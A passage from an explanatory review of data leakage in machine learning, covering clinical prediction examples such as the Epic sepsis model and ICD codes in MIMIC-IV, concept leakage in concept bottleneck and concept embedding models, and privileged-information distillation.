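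Kaufman and colleagues recommend that developers keep track of what was known when, and then observe a *learn-predict separation* by building training examples only from information that would be legitimate for the predictions the model has to make. This remedy covers more than unavailable facts. Roth (2026) notes in *Which Leakage Types Matter?* that Kaufman and colleagues distinguish illegitimate features, such as a laboratory result that no new patient will have, from illegitimate training examples, such as a copy of a test case.

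### Why a held-out test set misses it

Developers normally guard against inflated accuracy by testing the model on examples they kept out of training. This exposes a model that has memorized its training data, but not one that relies on an illegitimate feature, because the feature is in the test data too.

A random split puts complete rows $(x, u, y)$, where $u$ is the unavailable fact, in both the training and test sets, so the test estimates how accurate the model $f(x, u)$ is on further complete rows. That estimate may be excellent, but $u$ is missing when the model is deployed, and no number of complete test rows will show how accurate the model is without it.

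In a 2008 contest to find breast cancer in mammograms, Rosset and colleagues found that patients' ID numbers predicted the disease. The training data covered 1,712 patients, of whom 118 had cancer. Among the 254 patients with IDs below 20,000, 36% had cancer, compared with less than 2% in each of the two higher ID ranges. The organizers later explained that they had combined data from different periods to get more positive cases. The pattern also held in the test data, so Rosset and colleagues added the ID to their model and won. In a clinic, the ID would help only if new patients' numbers came from the same accidental mixture.

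Reported accuracy can be misleading even when a model is tested on data from a later period. Chiavegatto Filho, Batista and dos Santos (2021), in *Data Leakage in Health Outcomes Prediction With Machine Learning*, criticized a model that predicted who would develop hypertension within a year. Its developers had validated it on unseen data from the following year. According to Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, the model's features included drugs for hypertension. Doctors prescribe those drugs every year, so they reveal the outcome in the later data too.

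Sometimes the only sign of this problem in the reported results is that they look too good. In another 2008 contest, entrants built models to detect pneumonia from hospital records. The organizers had deleted the pneumonia codes, so patients with no other diagnosis had no diagnosis codes left. Rosset and colleagues measured performance by AUC (or AUROC), the probability that a model ranks a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A logistic regression that treated the number of codes as a quantity had an AUC of 0.80 on held-out data. When they treated that number as a category, so that the model could give "zero codes" its own weight, the AUC rose to 0.88. So large a gain from a small change should make a developer suspicious, but only someone who knows how the records were prepared can explain it.

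### How often researchers make this mistake

Kapoor and Narayanan's survey is the best-known evidence that leakage is widespread. They sort it into eight types, which fall into three groups:

- **Poor separation of training and test data** (four types). Researchers have no test set, preprocess both sets together, select features using both, or leave duplicates across the two.
- **Illegitimate features** (one type). Kapoor and Narayanan don't subdivide this group, because deciding whether a feature is legitimate takes knowledge of the particular problem.
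- **A test set that doesn't match the claim** (three types). The test data predate the training data, the two sets share people or other related units, or the sampling is biased.

Kapoor and Narayanan found 22 reviews that together identified leakage in 294 papers across 17 fields. By May 2024, their running list, Princeton's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had grown to 41 reviews, 648 papers and 30 fields. They consider their count a lower bound, since most reviewers read the papers but not the code. The count isn't an error rate, because they collected reviews that had found problems.

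These totals are also limited evidence about unavailable facts. Only seven of the 41 reviews on the list report illegitimate features. One of the seven, a large review in law, found problems in 156 of 171 papers, but on the list that count covers three types of leakage combined.

Kapoor and Narayanan also re-analyzed research on predicting civil wars, where several papers had reported that complex machine-learning models greatly outperformed logistic regression. They found 124 papers in a search, and 12 of these predicted civil war, used a train-test split and shared their complete code and data. Four of the 12 contained leakage, and they were the only four that claimed the complex models were better. When the errors were corrected, the advantage disappeared in three of the papers and shrank from 0.14 to 0.01 in AUC in the fourth. This is strong evidence that leakage can create a whole finding,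 but only one of the four papers used illegitimate features (stand-ins for the outcome), while the other three had mishandled missing values.

More recent counts of leakage vary a lot by field and by what the reviewers looked for. *Machine learning approaches for risk prediction in aortic dissection*, a 2026 review of 40 studies, found that more than 60% selected features or filled in missing values before splitting the data. *Are AI Neuroimaging Models Ready for Clinical Use?*, also from 2026, rated 85 of 91 studies at low risk of leakage. The ratings were based on how the studies reported handling and partitioning their data, so a study that split its data properly but used an illegitimate feature could still be rated low risk. Leakage in individual studies can also affect meta-analyses that include them. In *Data leakage in machine learning studies creep into meta-analytic estimates*,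 van de Mortel and van Wingen (2025) argue that this happened in a meta-analysis of whether brain scans predict the outcome of depression treatment.

Roth measured the effect of some of these mistakes on 2,047 tabular datasets. Rescaling or otherwise preprocessing the full dataset before splitting it changed AUC by 0.005 or less on average, while using the test data to choose among models raised it by 0.040. Roth didn't test adding a feature that would be unavailable in deployment, and there is no reason to expect that effect to be similarly small. It depends on how much the missing fact reveals about the answer and doesn't shrink as the dataset grows.

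### Sepsis alerts and the doctor's own suspicion

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that contributes to about a third of hospital deaths in the United States. Early treatment helps, so many American hospitals run software that is supposed to warn of sepsis. One of the most widely used programs, the Epic sepsis model, computes a risk score from 0 to 100 for each patient every 20 minutes. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) investigated whether the model warns doctors of anything they don't already suspect.

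The study covered 77,582 hospitalizations at the University of Michigan between 2018 and 2020, of which 3,766 (4.9%) involved sepsis. For each one, it used the highest score the model had produced before a cutoff, because an alert fires the first time the score crosses the hospital's threshold of six. It compared three progressively earlier cutoffs. The first was discharge. The second was the moment the patient met the formal criteria for sepsis, which is the usual choice in evaluations. The third was either that moment or a clinician's first order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test, whichever came first, since such an order suggests that someone already suspects sepsis.

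| Scores counted | AUC | Share of sepsis cases flagged | Share of flagged cases with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before the criteria and before the first order | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Before doctors acted, the model did no better than chance. The 5% in the last row roughly equals the share of all hospitalizations that involved sepsis, so the staff learned almost nothing from an alert at that stage.

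When a doctor suspects an infection and orders a blood culture, the order enters the record at once and reveals that suspicion before any result comes back. A model that has learned that such orders tend to precede sepsis then raises its score. Kamran and colleagues describe this as looking over clinicians' shoulders. They found that orders preceded the formal criteria in 84.8% of sepsis cases. Of the four kinds of order, blood cultures mattered most. When the researchers counted only scores from before the culture order, AUC fell from 0.62 to 0.53, whereas with fluids it fell only to 0.61. This makes sense, because doctors may order a culture when they strongly suspect sepsis.

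*Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* reports a survey in which 153 clinicians read vignettes based on eight real cases. On average, they recommended starting antibiotics 7.0 hours before the patient met Sepsis-3, a common definition of sepsis. A model can therefore predict sepsis hours before its official onset and still do so after a clinician would have started treatment.

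The drop could instead occur because prediction is harder early on, when the record contains less. The median sepsis patient had 22 laboratory and medication orders at the first sign of treatment and 79 on meeting the sepsis criteria. Kamran and colleagues checked this explanation with a simple model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but no orders. Its AUC fell from 0.60 to 0.51 with the earlier cutoff, a drop of 0.09, compared with 0.15 for the Epic model. Roughly, then, more than half of the Epic model's drop comes from the harder task and the rest from its reliance on orders. The exact split is uncertain because the comparison covers only two models at one hospital, but under either explanation the Epic model is of little use before doctors suspect sepsis.

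The orders are in the record when the Epic model runs, and the model may read them. They are illegitimate features because the alert is meant to warn doctors of sepsis before they have recognized it themselves. The same orders would be legitimate features if the purpose were to count sepsis cases for a hospital's annual report.

### Diagnosis codes, and why readability doesn't help

Hospitals summarize each stay in standard diagnosis codes called ICD codes. According to *Challenges and Recommendations for Electronic Health Records Data Extraction and Preparation*, coders typically assign them for billing after discharge, and the codes don't show when a doctor made the diagnosis. A model that predicts whether a patient will die in hospital therefore can't use the codes from the same stay.

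In *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*, Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained models on only the diagnosis codes from 422,534 admissions in MIMIC-IV, a public database of hospital records. They split the data by admission date and removed patients from the test set who also appeared in training, so the split was sound. A logistic regression reached an AUC of 0.976, higher than the AUCs of published models that also used vital signs, laboratory values and the rest of the record.

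Ramadan and colleagues then reviewed 100 prediction studies that used MIMIC-IV or its predecessor. Of the 92 that predicted something about the current stay, 37 (40%) used diagnosis codes from that stay as features, even though the documentation of both databases warns against it. The review didn't measure how much the codes inflated the 37 studies' results. Some codes are also less of a problem than others, since staff usually know about a chronic condition such as diabetes when the patient arrives.

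Logistic regression is about as readable as a model can be. It adds up one weight for each code that is present,

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \sum_j \beta_j u_j,$$

where $p$ is the predicted probability of death and $u_j$ is 1 if code $j$ is on the record and 0 if not. A paper scorecard with points for each risk factor has the same structure, and so can the label predictor of a CBM. Each code multiplies the odds of death by a fixed number. In Ramadan and colleagues' model, that number is 220 for cardiac arrest, 113 for brain death and 98 for an encounter for palliative care.

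This model is easy to understand, but it can't be used as intended at admission. If a patient's other codes put the risk of death at 2%, a palliative-care code multiplies the odds by 98, which raises the risk to 67%. On the day of admission, the model's estimate is still 2% because the palliative-care code is added only after discharge, when it is already known whether the patient survived. The Epic sepsis model is also a logistic regression, although it is proprietary.

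Readability makes this kind of leakage easier to find. A doctor who sees "brain death" near the top of a list of predictors will object immediately, but might never notice it inside a large neural network. The same list also includes transient visual loss and chronic glomerulonephritis, a kidney disease. Either could be an old diagnosis or one made on the final day of the stay, and a reader can't tell which from the name. A readable model shows which facts it uses, but finding out when each became available requires the history of the data. Even a timestamp can mislead. For example, hospitals flag some codes as "present on admission", but they assign the flag after the code. Ramadan and colleagues recommend using the time when the record system stored each value.

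### When the charge applies to a concept bottleneck model

A deployed CBM receives only $x$, so its concept labels are never inputs, unlike the diagnosis codes. Whether they count as leakage depends partly on the definition. Ghani and colleagues define leakage as a model having access in training to data it wouldn't have in deployment. Read literally, that definition covers every CBM and all learning from privileged information. It also covers ordinary supervised learning, because the correct answer $y$ is never available at deployment either. Rosset and colleagues' rule is more useful here. It restricts what $x$ may contain but allows $y$ to come later, since the purpose of training is to learn from cases whose outcomes are known.

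Concept labels used as training targets have the same status as $y$. Even if a specialist spent an expensive hour labeling each image, the labels don't inflate the model's accuracy as long as the test gives the model only what it will have in use. The same holds if the specialist relied on a laboratory result, because the test will count any errors caused by concepts the encoder couldn't predict from the image. Such labels may train the model poorly or make its explanations misleading, but those problems are separate from whether its reported accuracy is misleading. Koh and colleagues measured their task errors for knees and birds on images alone, so unavailable facts don't make those figures misleading.

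The charge does apply when someone feeds the recorded concepts to the label predictor at test time. The concepts are then features and have to meet the same standard as any other feature. A biopsy result that new patients won't have is as illegitimate an input as a discharge code, so the 95% in the earlier biopsy example isn't a valid figure.

*Interventions* raise the same problem for individual concepts. The accuracy gained by replacing the encoder's reading of a marker with the recorded biopsy result does not show that the model benefits from human correction, because a radiologist with only the image may read the marker no better than the encoder does.

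A less obvious problem arises when the labels were computed from the features. Ben Ammar and Karamti (2026), in *Label leakage unmasked*, examined two public datasets for autism screening on which earlier studies had reported accuracies above 95%. The toddler dataset contains a ten-item questionnaire, and its "autism traits" label is positive whenever the questionnaire score exceeds 3. A model that receives the ten answers therefore only has to learn to add them up. When Ben Ammar and Karamti removed the questionnaire from a combined dataset of 7,129 people and left only facts such as age, sex and family history, their best model had an AUC of 0.766. The questionnaire answers would be available in use, but the high accuracy is still misleading because readers take it to measure how well the model detects autism, when it measures agreement with a scoring rule. The 0.766 can be misread in the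 same way, since it measures how well the remaining facts predict the questionnaire result.

In a CBM, the recorded concepts can instead depend on the answer. Suppose that in the biopsy example the annotators never looked at the biopsies and marked "marker present" for every patient they knew to be ill. The recorded concept is then a copy of the diagnosis, so true-concept accuracy rises from 95% to 100%, but accuracy in use stays at 77% because the image contains no more information than before. The model would also appear to explain its diagnosis by the marker when its "marker" score is a prediction of the diagnosis, and an intervention with the recorded label would give the model the answer. Class-level labels also depend on the answer, since a bird's species determines every concept label its photograph gets. If no two species share the same list of concepts, a label predictor can identify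 every bird from the recorded list alone.

Restricting a model to $x$ also does not prevent leakage in $x$ itself. A CBM that reads hospital records could predict the concept "suspected infection" from an order for a blood culture, and would then have the same weakness as the Epic model despite using a readable concept. More ordinary types of leakage are also possible. The bird photographs overlap with ImageNet, so some images may appear in both the training and test data. The knee study includes several observations of some patients, which would have been a problem if Koh and colleagues had split the data by x-ray, but they split it by patient.

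## The dispute over concept scores that carry more than their labels

Unlike dataset leakage, concept leakage usually doesn't make a model look more accurate in testing than it will be in use. When a concept score carries more than its label, the extra information comes from the image or record the model receives, so the deployed model will have it too. The dispute is about the model's explanation. A doctor who sees "bone spur: yes" beside a severity grade will assume the grade depends on the bone spur, but it may depend on something else in the x-ray that the score also encodes.

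### How a score of 0.83 can carry the answer

Suppose a model has to tell cats from dogs, with equal numbers of each, and its only concept is "fur". Every animal in the data has fur, so the concept label is always "yes", and a label predictor that receives only this label has to guess. The encoder outputs 0.93 for cats and 0.83 for dogs. Both scores round to "yes", so concept accuracy is 100%. But a label predictor that receives the scores can answer "cat" above 0.88 and "dog" below it, and be right every time. *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) gives a similar example in which the model compares its scores for "fur" and "tail".

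Joint training encourages this. The usual concept loss for a true "yes" is the negative logarithm of the score, which is 0.07 at 0.93 and 0.19 at 0.83. Lowering the score for dogs therefore adds about 0.057 to the average concept loss, but it reduces the task loss from 0.69, the value for a coin flip, to nearly zero. The leak lowers the total loss unless $\lambda$, the weight on the concept loss, is above about 12. Even then, the encoder can use closer scores, such as 0.93 and 0.92, which lower the total loss up to a $\lambda$ of about 128. The label predictor can make up for the smaller gap with larger weights.

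Interventions on such a model can make it less accurate. If a user confirms the fur by setting the score to 1, the model predicts "cat" every time and its accuracy drops to 50%. The user was right about the fur but overwrote the information the model used.

The same thing can happen when the encoder trains only on concept labels. In *Towards Learning to Explain with Concept Bottleneck Models*, Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues (2022) built a dataset of four clusters of points, with a concept that was easy to predict but unrelated to the answer. The label predictor was 49.5% accurate when it received *hard* concepts (scores rounded to yes or no) and 85.6% accurate when it received *soft* concepts (the raw probabilities). Some clusters lie farther from the boundary between "yes" and "no" and get more extreme scores, so the label predictor can recover the answer from how extreme the scores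 are.

Rounding prevents this but also discards genuine uncertainty. In another dataset from Lockhart and colleagues, every point with one of the two answers was ambiguous about the concept, so uncertainty about the concept helped predict the answer. Accuracy was 99.7% with soft concepts and 51.9% with hard ones. As a compromise, they run the encoder many times with random neurons switched off, round each result and average the votes. This gave 95.2% accuracy on the ambiguous dataset and 49.7% on the four clusters, where anything above 50% would have indicated a leak. The votes still carry information about the answer that the concept label lacks, so a strict definition would count this as leakage.

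### The first experiments

Margeloiu and colleagues showed in 2021 that jointly trained concept bottleneck models (CBMs) leak information. According to Espinosa Zarlenga, they used saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that influence a score, and found that an encoder can predict a concept accurately without relying only on that concept's features.

Later that year, Mahinpei and colleagues found leakage under sequential training. As Lockhart and colleagues describe the test, the model had to decide whether a handwritten digit was odd or even using only two concepts, "is a 3" and "is a 4". Mahinpei and colleagues removed every 3 and 4 from the training and test data, so both labels were "no" for every image. The model still reached about 69% accuracy. In a similar test, Lockhart and colleagues got 67.3% with soft concepts and 50.5% with hard ones.

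Havasi and colleagues measured leakage on the bird photographs. They counted a concept prediction as correct only if all 112 concepts were right.

| Model | All 112 concepts right | Species right |
|---|---|---|
| Soft, joint, $\lambda = 0.01$ | 0.1% | 82.1% |
| Soft, joint, $\lambda = 1$ | 47.7% | 75.4% |
| Hard | 68.0% | 79.5% |
| Hard, autoregressive | 81.4% | 81.7% |

The model in the first row almost never predicted every concept correctly, yet it identified most of the birds. Havasi and colleagues conclude that its scores must be leaking information. The table doesn't prove this, since a list of concepts with a few errors may still be enough to identify a species. Their intervention test is better evidence. As they replaced predicted concepts with the recorded ones, the accuracy of the sequential and joint soft models fell, and these models still made mistakes with every recorded concept.

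Havasi and colleagues also asked why hard models tend to be less accurate. One reason is that an ordinary encoder predicts each concept separately, so it can't represent the fact that "fur" and "scales" exclude each other. Their *autoregressive* encoder predicts the concepts one at a time and uses the earlier predictions as inputs for the later ones. This nearly closed the gap on birds. (The birds are a favorable case, because with class-level labels, getting the whole list right amounts to naming the species.)

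The other reason is that the concepts may leave out information that helps predict the label. To supply it, Havasi and colleagues added a *side channel*, a set of unnamed yes-or-no variables that the model also predicts from the input and passes to the label predictor. When they trained on only some of the bird concepts, a side channel of 100 variables brought the hard model up to the soft joint model's accuracy. A second small network can instead guess the side variables from the named concepts. The prediction then depends only on those concepts, and accuracy falls back to that of a model without the side channel. A user can therefore find out how much the model depends on unnamed information.

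They also defined a completeness score,

$$\frac{I(Y;C)}{I(Y;C,X)},$$

which is 1 when the input adds nothing about the answer beyond the concepts. As they added bird concepts, the score reached 1 while accuracy on the recorded labels was still rising. Their explanation is that some labels describe things the photograph doesn't show, such as the color of a hidden belly. These labels help a predictor that receives them, but no encoder could read them off the image. A completeness score of 1 is therefore no guarantee that the concepts are available at deployment, as the biopsy marker showed.

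### Measuring the excess

To measure leakage, Parisini and colleagues, in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, compare the information in the predicted scores with the information in the recorded labels. Let $\hat{c}_i$ be the score for concept $i$, $c_i$ its recorded label and $H$ the entropy, the total uncertainty in a variable. Their *concepts-task leakage* is

$$\mathrm{CTL}_i = \frac{\max\{0,\; I(\hat{c}_i;y) - I(c_i;y)\}}{H(y)},$$

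the share of uncertainty about the answer that the score removes beyond what the label removes. In the example of the cats and dogs, the label removes none and the score removes all of it, so the CTL is 1, the highest possible value. Their *interconcept leakage* applies the same idea to pairs of concepts:

$$\mathrm{ICL}_{ij} = \max\{0,\; N(\hat{c}_i,\hat{c}_j) - N(c_i,c_j)\}, \qquad N(a,b) = \frac{I(a;b)}{\sqrt{H(a)\,H(b)}}.$$

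Here $N$ is the information that two variables share, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The ICL is positive when two scores predict each other better than the two labels do, for example because the score for "black wing" also encodes the color of the tail. This extra information can help a model recover from a badly predicted concept. Parisini and colleagues average each measure over the concepts to get a value for the whole model.

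Ordinary accuracy figures can fail to reveal leakage. Parisini and colleagues trained two models on images of simple 3D shapes, and both reached 100% concept and task accuracy. When the researchers supplied the true concepts, one model's task accuracy stayed at 100% and the other's fell by 67 percentage points. Two leakage measures, CTL and ICL, distinguished the models. Across eight datasets, the correlation between a model's CTL and its loss of accuracy under interventions ranged from 0.49 to 0.84. It was weakest on photographs of skin lesions, the only medical data in the study.

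Both measures have a weakness when labels depend on facts missing from the input. In the biopsy example, the recorded marker removes 0.71 of the one bit of uncertainty about the disease, and the encoder's reading removes 0.22. Suppose the image also contained a second sign of the disease, unrelated to the marker, and the encoder mixed it into the marker score until the score removed 0.60 bits. The CTL would still be zero, because 0.60 is less than 0.71. Parisini and colleagues interpret a score less informative than its label as a sign of poor concept learning, but a poorly learned concept can also leak.

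A simpler measure has the same problem. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) defines leakage as the amount by which a model's accuracy exceeds that of the best possible predictor using the true concepts. In the biopsy example that predictor is right 95% of the time, so a leaking model's accuracy could rise from 77% to 95% and this measure would still show no leakage.

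The CTL and ICL can also miss information that bypasses the concept scores. In *Measuring What Matters*, Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) tested an energy-based CBM that predicts the answer from its encoding of the image until someone intervenes. Both measures cover only the concept scores, so they could be near zero for a model of this kind even though its answers don't come from its concepts.

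Skirzyński and colleagues tested this more directly by rounding each of the model's concept scores to yes or no. Rounding doesn't switch any concept from "yes" to "no", so a model that relied only on the yes-or-no values would keep its accuracy. On artificial images of robots, with concepts that software had chosen or labeled, rounding lowered accuracy by about as much as supplying the true concepts did. For a *label-free* CBM, a variant built to work without human concept labels, supplying all the true values of machine-labeled concepts cut accuracy from 71.9% to 53.6%. But when the concepts came from the rule that determined the answer, every model gained more from the true values than from its own rounded ones.

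### What makes a model leak

Parisini and colleagues identify four main causes of leakage. The most familiar is a small $\lambda$. Raising it reduced leakage but never eliminated it, and above about 10 some models failed to learn the task or leaked more again. A second cause is a score format that can carry more information than the concept requires. With yes-or-no labels, raw unbounded scores leaked more than probabilities.

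Leaving out relevant concepts also encourages leakage, because the encoder can reduce the task loss by putting the missing information into the remaining scores. When Parisini and colleagues removed concepts, leakage rose in 14 of 15 comparisons. The last cause is a label predictor that is too simple. If the answer depends on a combination of concepts that a linear rule can't express, the encoder can build that combination into the scores. Leakage rose in 7 of 9 such comparisons. Developers often choose a linear rule to make the model easier to read, even though that choice can encourage leakage.

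Labels that rest on unavailable facts are not on their list, but a small calculation suggests that such labels make leaking easier, because slightly distorting an already uncertain score adds little to the concept loss. Suppose the image settles a concept completely, and the encoder gives half of the "yes" cases a score of 1 and the other half 0.94 to encode something else. This adds 0.031 to the average concept loss. If the image instead supports only an 80% probability and the encoder uses 0.83 and 0.77, the gap between the scores is the same, but the added loss is only 0.003.

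### Concept embedding models

*Concept embedding models* (CEMs), which Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues introduced in 2022, give each concept more room by design. From each image, the encoder computes two lists of numbers per concept, $v_i^{+}$ for "present" and $v_i^{-}$ for "absent", as well as the usual score $\hat{c}_i$. The label predictor receives the mixture

$$\hat{c}_i\,v_i^{+} + (1 - \hat{c}_i)\,v_i^{-}.$$

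An intervention sets the score to 1 or 0, which selects one of the two lists. The concept loss applies only to the score, so the lists can carry almost anything else that helps predict the answer. CEMs often match the accuracy of unrestricted networks.

Parisini and colleagues think that this accuracy comes largely from leakage. In their experiments, a CEM's accuracy rose when its lists carried more information about the answer, but not when it predicted the concepts more accurately. They also cite an earlier finding that CEMs trained on birds were about as accurate with 90% of the concepts removed. Stronger concept supervision reduces leakage in ordinary CBMs, but in CEMs it increased the information that each list carried about other concepts.

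They also describe a subtler problem, *alignment leakage*. To make CEMs respond well to interventions, developers randomly replace scores with the true values during training. The model can then learn to put more information about the answer into whichever list the true value selects. Part of the accuracy gain from a correct intervention then comes from selecting the list with more information, not from the label predictor making good use of the concept. Parisini and colleagues found this effect in two of five datasets, including the birds. They conclude that CEMs may be unsuitable for high-risk uses, and that a good response to interventions is not evidence against leakage in these models.

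### Why learning a concept does not exclude everything else

Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, trace leakage to the training objective. The concept loss requires concept $c_j$ to be recoverable from its part of the representation, $z_j$, but doesn't require $z_j$ to exclude other information. In the extreme case, $z_j$ could encode the whole image and still satisfy the concept loss perfectly. In statistical terms, $z_j$ is *sufficient* for the concept but need not be *minimal*.

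They therefore add a penalty on $I(Z_j;X \mid C_j)$, the information $z_j$ contains about the input beyond the concept. For a yes-or-no concept, the penalty pulls $z_j$ toward one fixed value for every "yes" and another for every "no". If every furry cat and dog had the same fur score, the score could no longer be used to tell the cats from the dogs.

To test this, Almudévar and colleagues measured how much the representation reveals about features outside the concept list, beyond what the concepts reveal. They expressed this as a share of the total uncertainty in those features. In one dataset, the task is to recognize which of four shapes is in a picture. The concepts include the object's color, and the features outside the list are the colors of the floor and walls.

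| Model | Shapes: outside information kept | Shapes: accuracy | Birds: outside information kept | Birds: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CBM | 18.1% | 100.0% | 3.8% | 77.6% |
| Weak penalty | 2.5% | 100.0% | 3.4% | 78.3% |
| Medium penalty | 0.2% | 32.2% | 2.8% | 77.4% |
| Strong penalty | 0.0% | 30.1% | 2.4% | 73.5% |

The concepts are almost useless for recognizing the shape, since guessing is right 25% of the time and the strictest model only 30.1%. The ordinary CBM still reaches 100% accuracy, nearly all of it from information that its concepts don't describe. With the weak penalty, accuracy was also 100% even though only 2.5% of the outside information was left, so a low leakage figure doesn't prove that a model is safe. The ordinary CBM also kept about a fifth of the information about the picture's orientation, which was irrelevant to the task.

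The bird data had less extra information to leak, and a strong penalty lowered task accuracy by four points. Almudévar and colleagues don't regard such losses as a defect of the method. Concept accuracy stayed about the same, so they think the concepts had never justified the lost task accuracy.

### The case for keeping some leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga thinks nobody will use a model this much less accurate. Concept labels are expensive, and developers can't know in advance every concept a task will need. In real datasets, $I(Y;X \mid C)$ is therefore well above zero, so the input contains useful information that the concepts lack, and a model restricted to the concepts can't use it. On this view, developers should try to control leakage instead of eliminating it.

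Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage *benign* when it meets two conditions. The first is sufficiency, $I(Y;R \mid C) \approx I(Y;X \mid C)$, where $R$ is the part of the representation that an intervention leaves unchanged. This means that $R$ contains nearly all the information about the label $Y$ that the input $X$ provides beyond the concepts $C$. The second condition is localization, which requires the information about each concept to be in the part that an intervention overwrites. A cat-and-dog model with benign leakage would keep the difference between cats and dogs in a separate variable, so confirming that the animal has fur would not erase that difference.

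To encourage this, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a term to the usual training loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{int}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\ell\big(f(g(x \mid C := c)),\, y\big)\big].$$

The notation $g(x \mid C := c)$ means that the encoder processes the input as usual, and then the training program sets every concept to its recorded value. The label predictor $f$ has to give the right answer from these values and from $R$. With the standard loss for classification and a flexible enough label predictor, the lowest achievable value of this term is

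$$H(Y \mid C, R) = H(Y \mid C) - I(Y;R \mid C).$$

The data determine $H(Y \mid C)$, so the encoder can lower the loss only by making $R$ carry information about the answer that the concepts lack.

The term doesn't guarantee localization, but Espinosa Zarlenga suggests that localization tends to emerge because networks tend to learn simple solutions, and using a supplied concept value is simpler than encoding it again elsewhere. In one experiment, an ordinary network was trained without any concept loss, but the new term was computed with the true concept values written into 22 of its neurons. Those neurons came to predict their concepts with an average AUC of 0.81, which supports the idea.

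The main experiment used birds with only 22 of the 112 concepts. It compared an independently trained CBM, which leaks little, with a *hybrid* CBM that had 500 extra unlabeled variables and was trained with the new term. The hybrid identified 73.3% of the birds correctly, against 47.6% for the independent CBM, while their concept AUCs were nearly the same, at 0.937 and 0.939. Interventions, which supply true concepts, also improved the hybrid's accuracy but hardly affected large hybrids trained without the new term. Results on four further tasks were similar for models whose interventions leave the leaked information in place. The new term can help less when interventions overwrite that information. For example, with 9 of 85 animal concepts, jointly trained CBMs started out more accurate than independent ones but lost some accuracy as interventions proceeded.

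Espinosa Zarlenga then checked whether the two bird models used the concepts in the same way. For each species, an average of 4.31 of the five concepts with the largest weights in the hybrid's label predictor were also in the independent CBM's top five. The overlap was 4.45 between two independent CBMs from different training runs, and only 2.01 for a hybrid without the new term. This is good evidence that the hybrid uses its concepts sensibly, but weaker evidence that they decide the answer, because 500 small weights can together outweigh five large ones. Given the two models' accuracies, the hybrid must be right and the independent CBM wrong on at least a quarter of the test set. For those birds, the 22 displayed concepts are probably not the whole reason for the hybrid's answer.

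Skirzyński and colleagues' experiments on robot images partly support the argument. When the concept list couldn't describe the feet of some robots, a standard CBM was 77.6% accurate and a CEM 85.8%, so the extra information recovered much of the loss. But no architecture they tested beat an unrestricted network's 88%, even with every listed concept corrected. The CEM's embeddings encoded the missing foot shape, but the label predictor made little use of it for kinds of feet absent from the training data.

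$\mathcal{L}_{\text{int}}$ is also limited by its reliance on the recorded labels. In the biopsy example, the image adds nothing once the biopsy result is known, so $R$ learns nothing from this term. The term also trains the label predictor on real biopsy results, which encourages the same overconfidence as independent training. The ordinary task loss counteracts this overconfidence, but Espinosa Zarlenga's experiments don't isolate labels that the input cannot determine.

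### What a reader may infer from the displayed concepts

Both sides accept that a model with an incomplete concept set must either lose accuracy or use information from outside the set, and that uncontrolled leakage can ruin interventions. They disagree about what a person should be able to conclude from looking at the concepts.

Parisini and colleagues call a model interpretable if a person can trace its output "deterministically and uniquely" to the concept values. Their example is a model that recommends cancer treatment from a local biopsy, using concepts such as tumor grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, so the model may learn to encode signs of spread in its score for tumor grade. A doctor who corrected the grade would then change the recommendation for reasons unrelated to the grade, and would see no sign of this on the screen.

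Espinosa Zarlenga proposes a weaker standard, under which concept predictions are a useful partial explanation if they are accurate, if correcting them improves the answer, and if the model weighs them roughly as a model without leakage would. Critics who call such a model uninterpretable should state a test that it fails. Parisini and colleagues' definition provides one, and the hybrid fails it because two birds with identical concept scores can get different answers.

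Espinosa Zarlenga replies that no model with an incomplete concept set can fully explain its predictions, whether it leaks or not. This is true of explaining why a bird belongs to its species, but not of explaining why the model gave its answer. When a model receives only hard concepts, a reader can recompute its answer from the list and, if the species is wrong, see which concept led to the mistake. The hybrid is right more often, but a reader can't tell from its 22 concepts whether they or the 500 unnamed variables determined its answer.

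Which of these matters more depends on why someone is reading the concepts. A birdwatcher giving the model a hint needs it to respond sensibly when a concept changes, and benign leakage allows that. A doctor deciding whether to overrule a recommendation needs to know whether anything off the list influenced it. An explicit side channel helps the doctor because developers can measure its influence, whereas information hidden inside a score for "fur" is much harder to separate out. Havasi and colleagues can remove the side channel's image-specific part, and Kalampalikis and colleagues limit its role during training and report how far predictions depend on it.

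The advice differs most when the concepts are clearly inadequate. Parisini and colleagues recommend first training several classifiers on the recorded concepts. If none is accurate enough and no further concepts are available, they would give up on a concept-based model for that dataset, whereas Espinosa Zarlenga would build one with benign leakage. Checking accuracy this way can mislead when the labels depend on facts unavailable at deployment. A classifier trained on the biopsy marker would pass with 95% accuracy, which no deployable model could match.

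## Whether training-only knowledge improves a model that works without it

A concept label that no deployed model could reproduce may still be worth having during training if it leads to a more accurate model. Results on proteins, simulated data and knee x-rays suggest that it can. But a model trained with privileged information usually differs from the ordinary model in other ways, such as its architecture or total training time, and these could also explain a gain. Provodin and colleagues, at Eindhoven University of Technology and Booking.com, re-ran some of the best-known experiments to check for such explanations. Their interest was practical, because a shopper's clicks predict a purchase well but a website has to make its prediction before the clicks happen.

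### Re-running the distillation experiments

In generalized distillation, a student model learns partly from the soft labels of a teacher that had privileged information. Lopez-Paz and colleagues found large gains from this method in two simulations, which Provodin and colleagues repeated with more training examples.

| Training examples | Distance from boundary: student alone | Distance from boundary: with teacher | Three relevant features: student alone | Three relevant features: with teacher |
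|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 87% | 95% | 84% | 96% |
| 500 | 92% | 95% | 92% | 97% |
| 1,000 | 94% | 95% | 95% | 97% |
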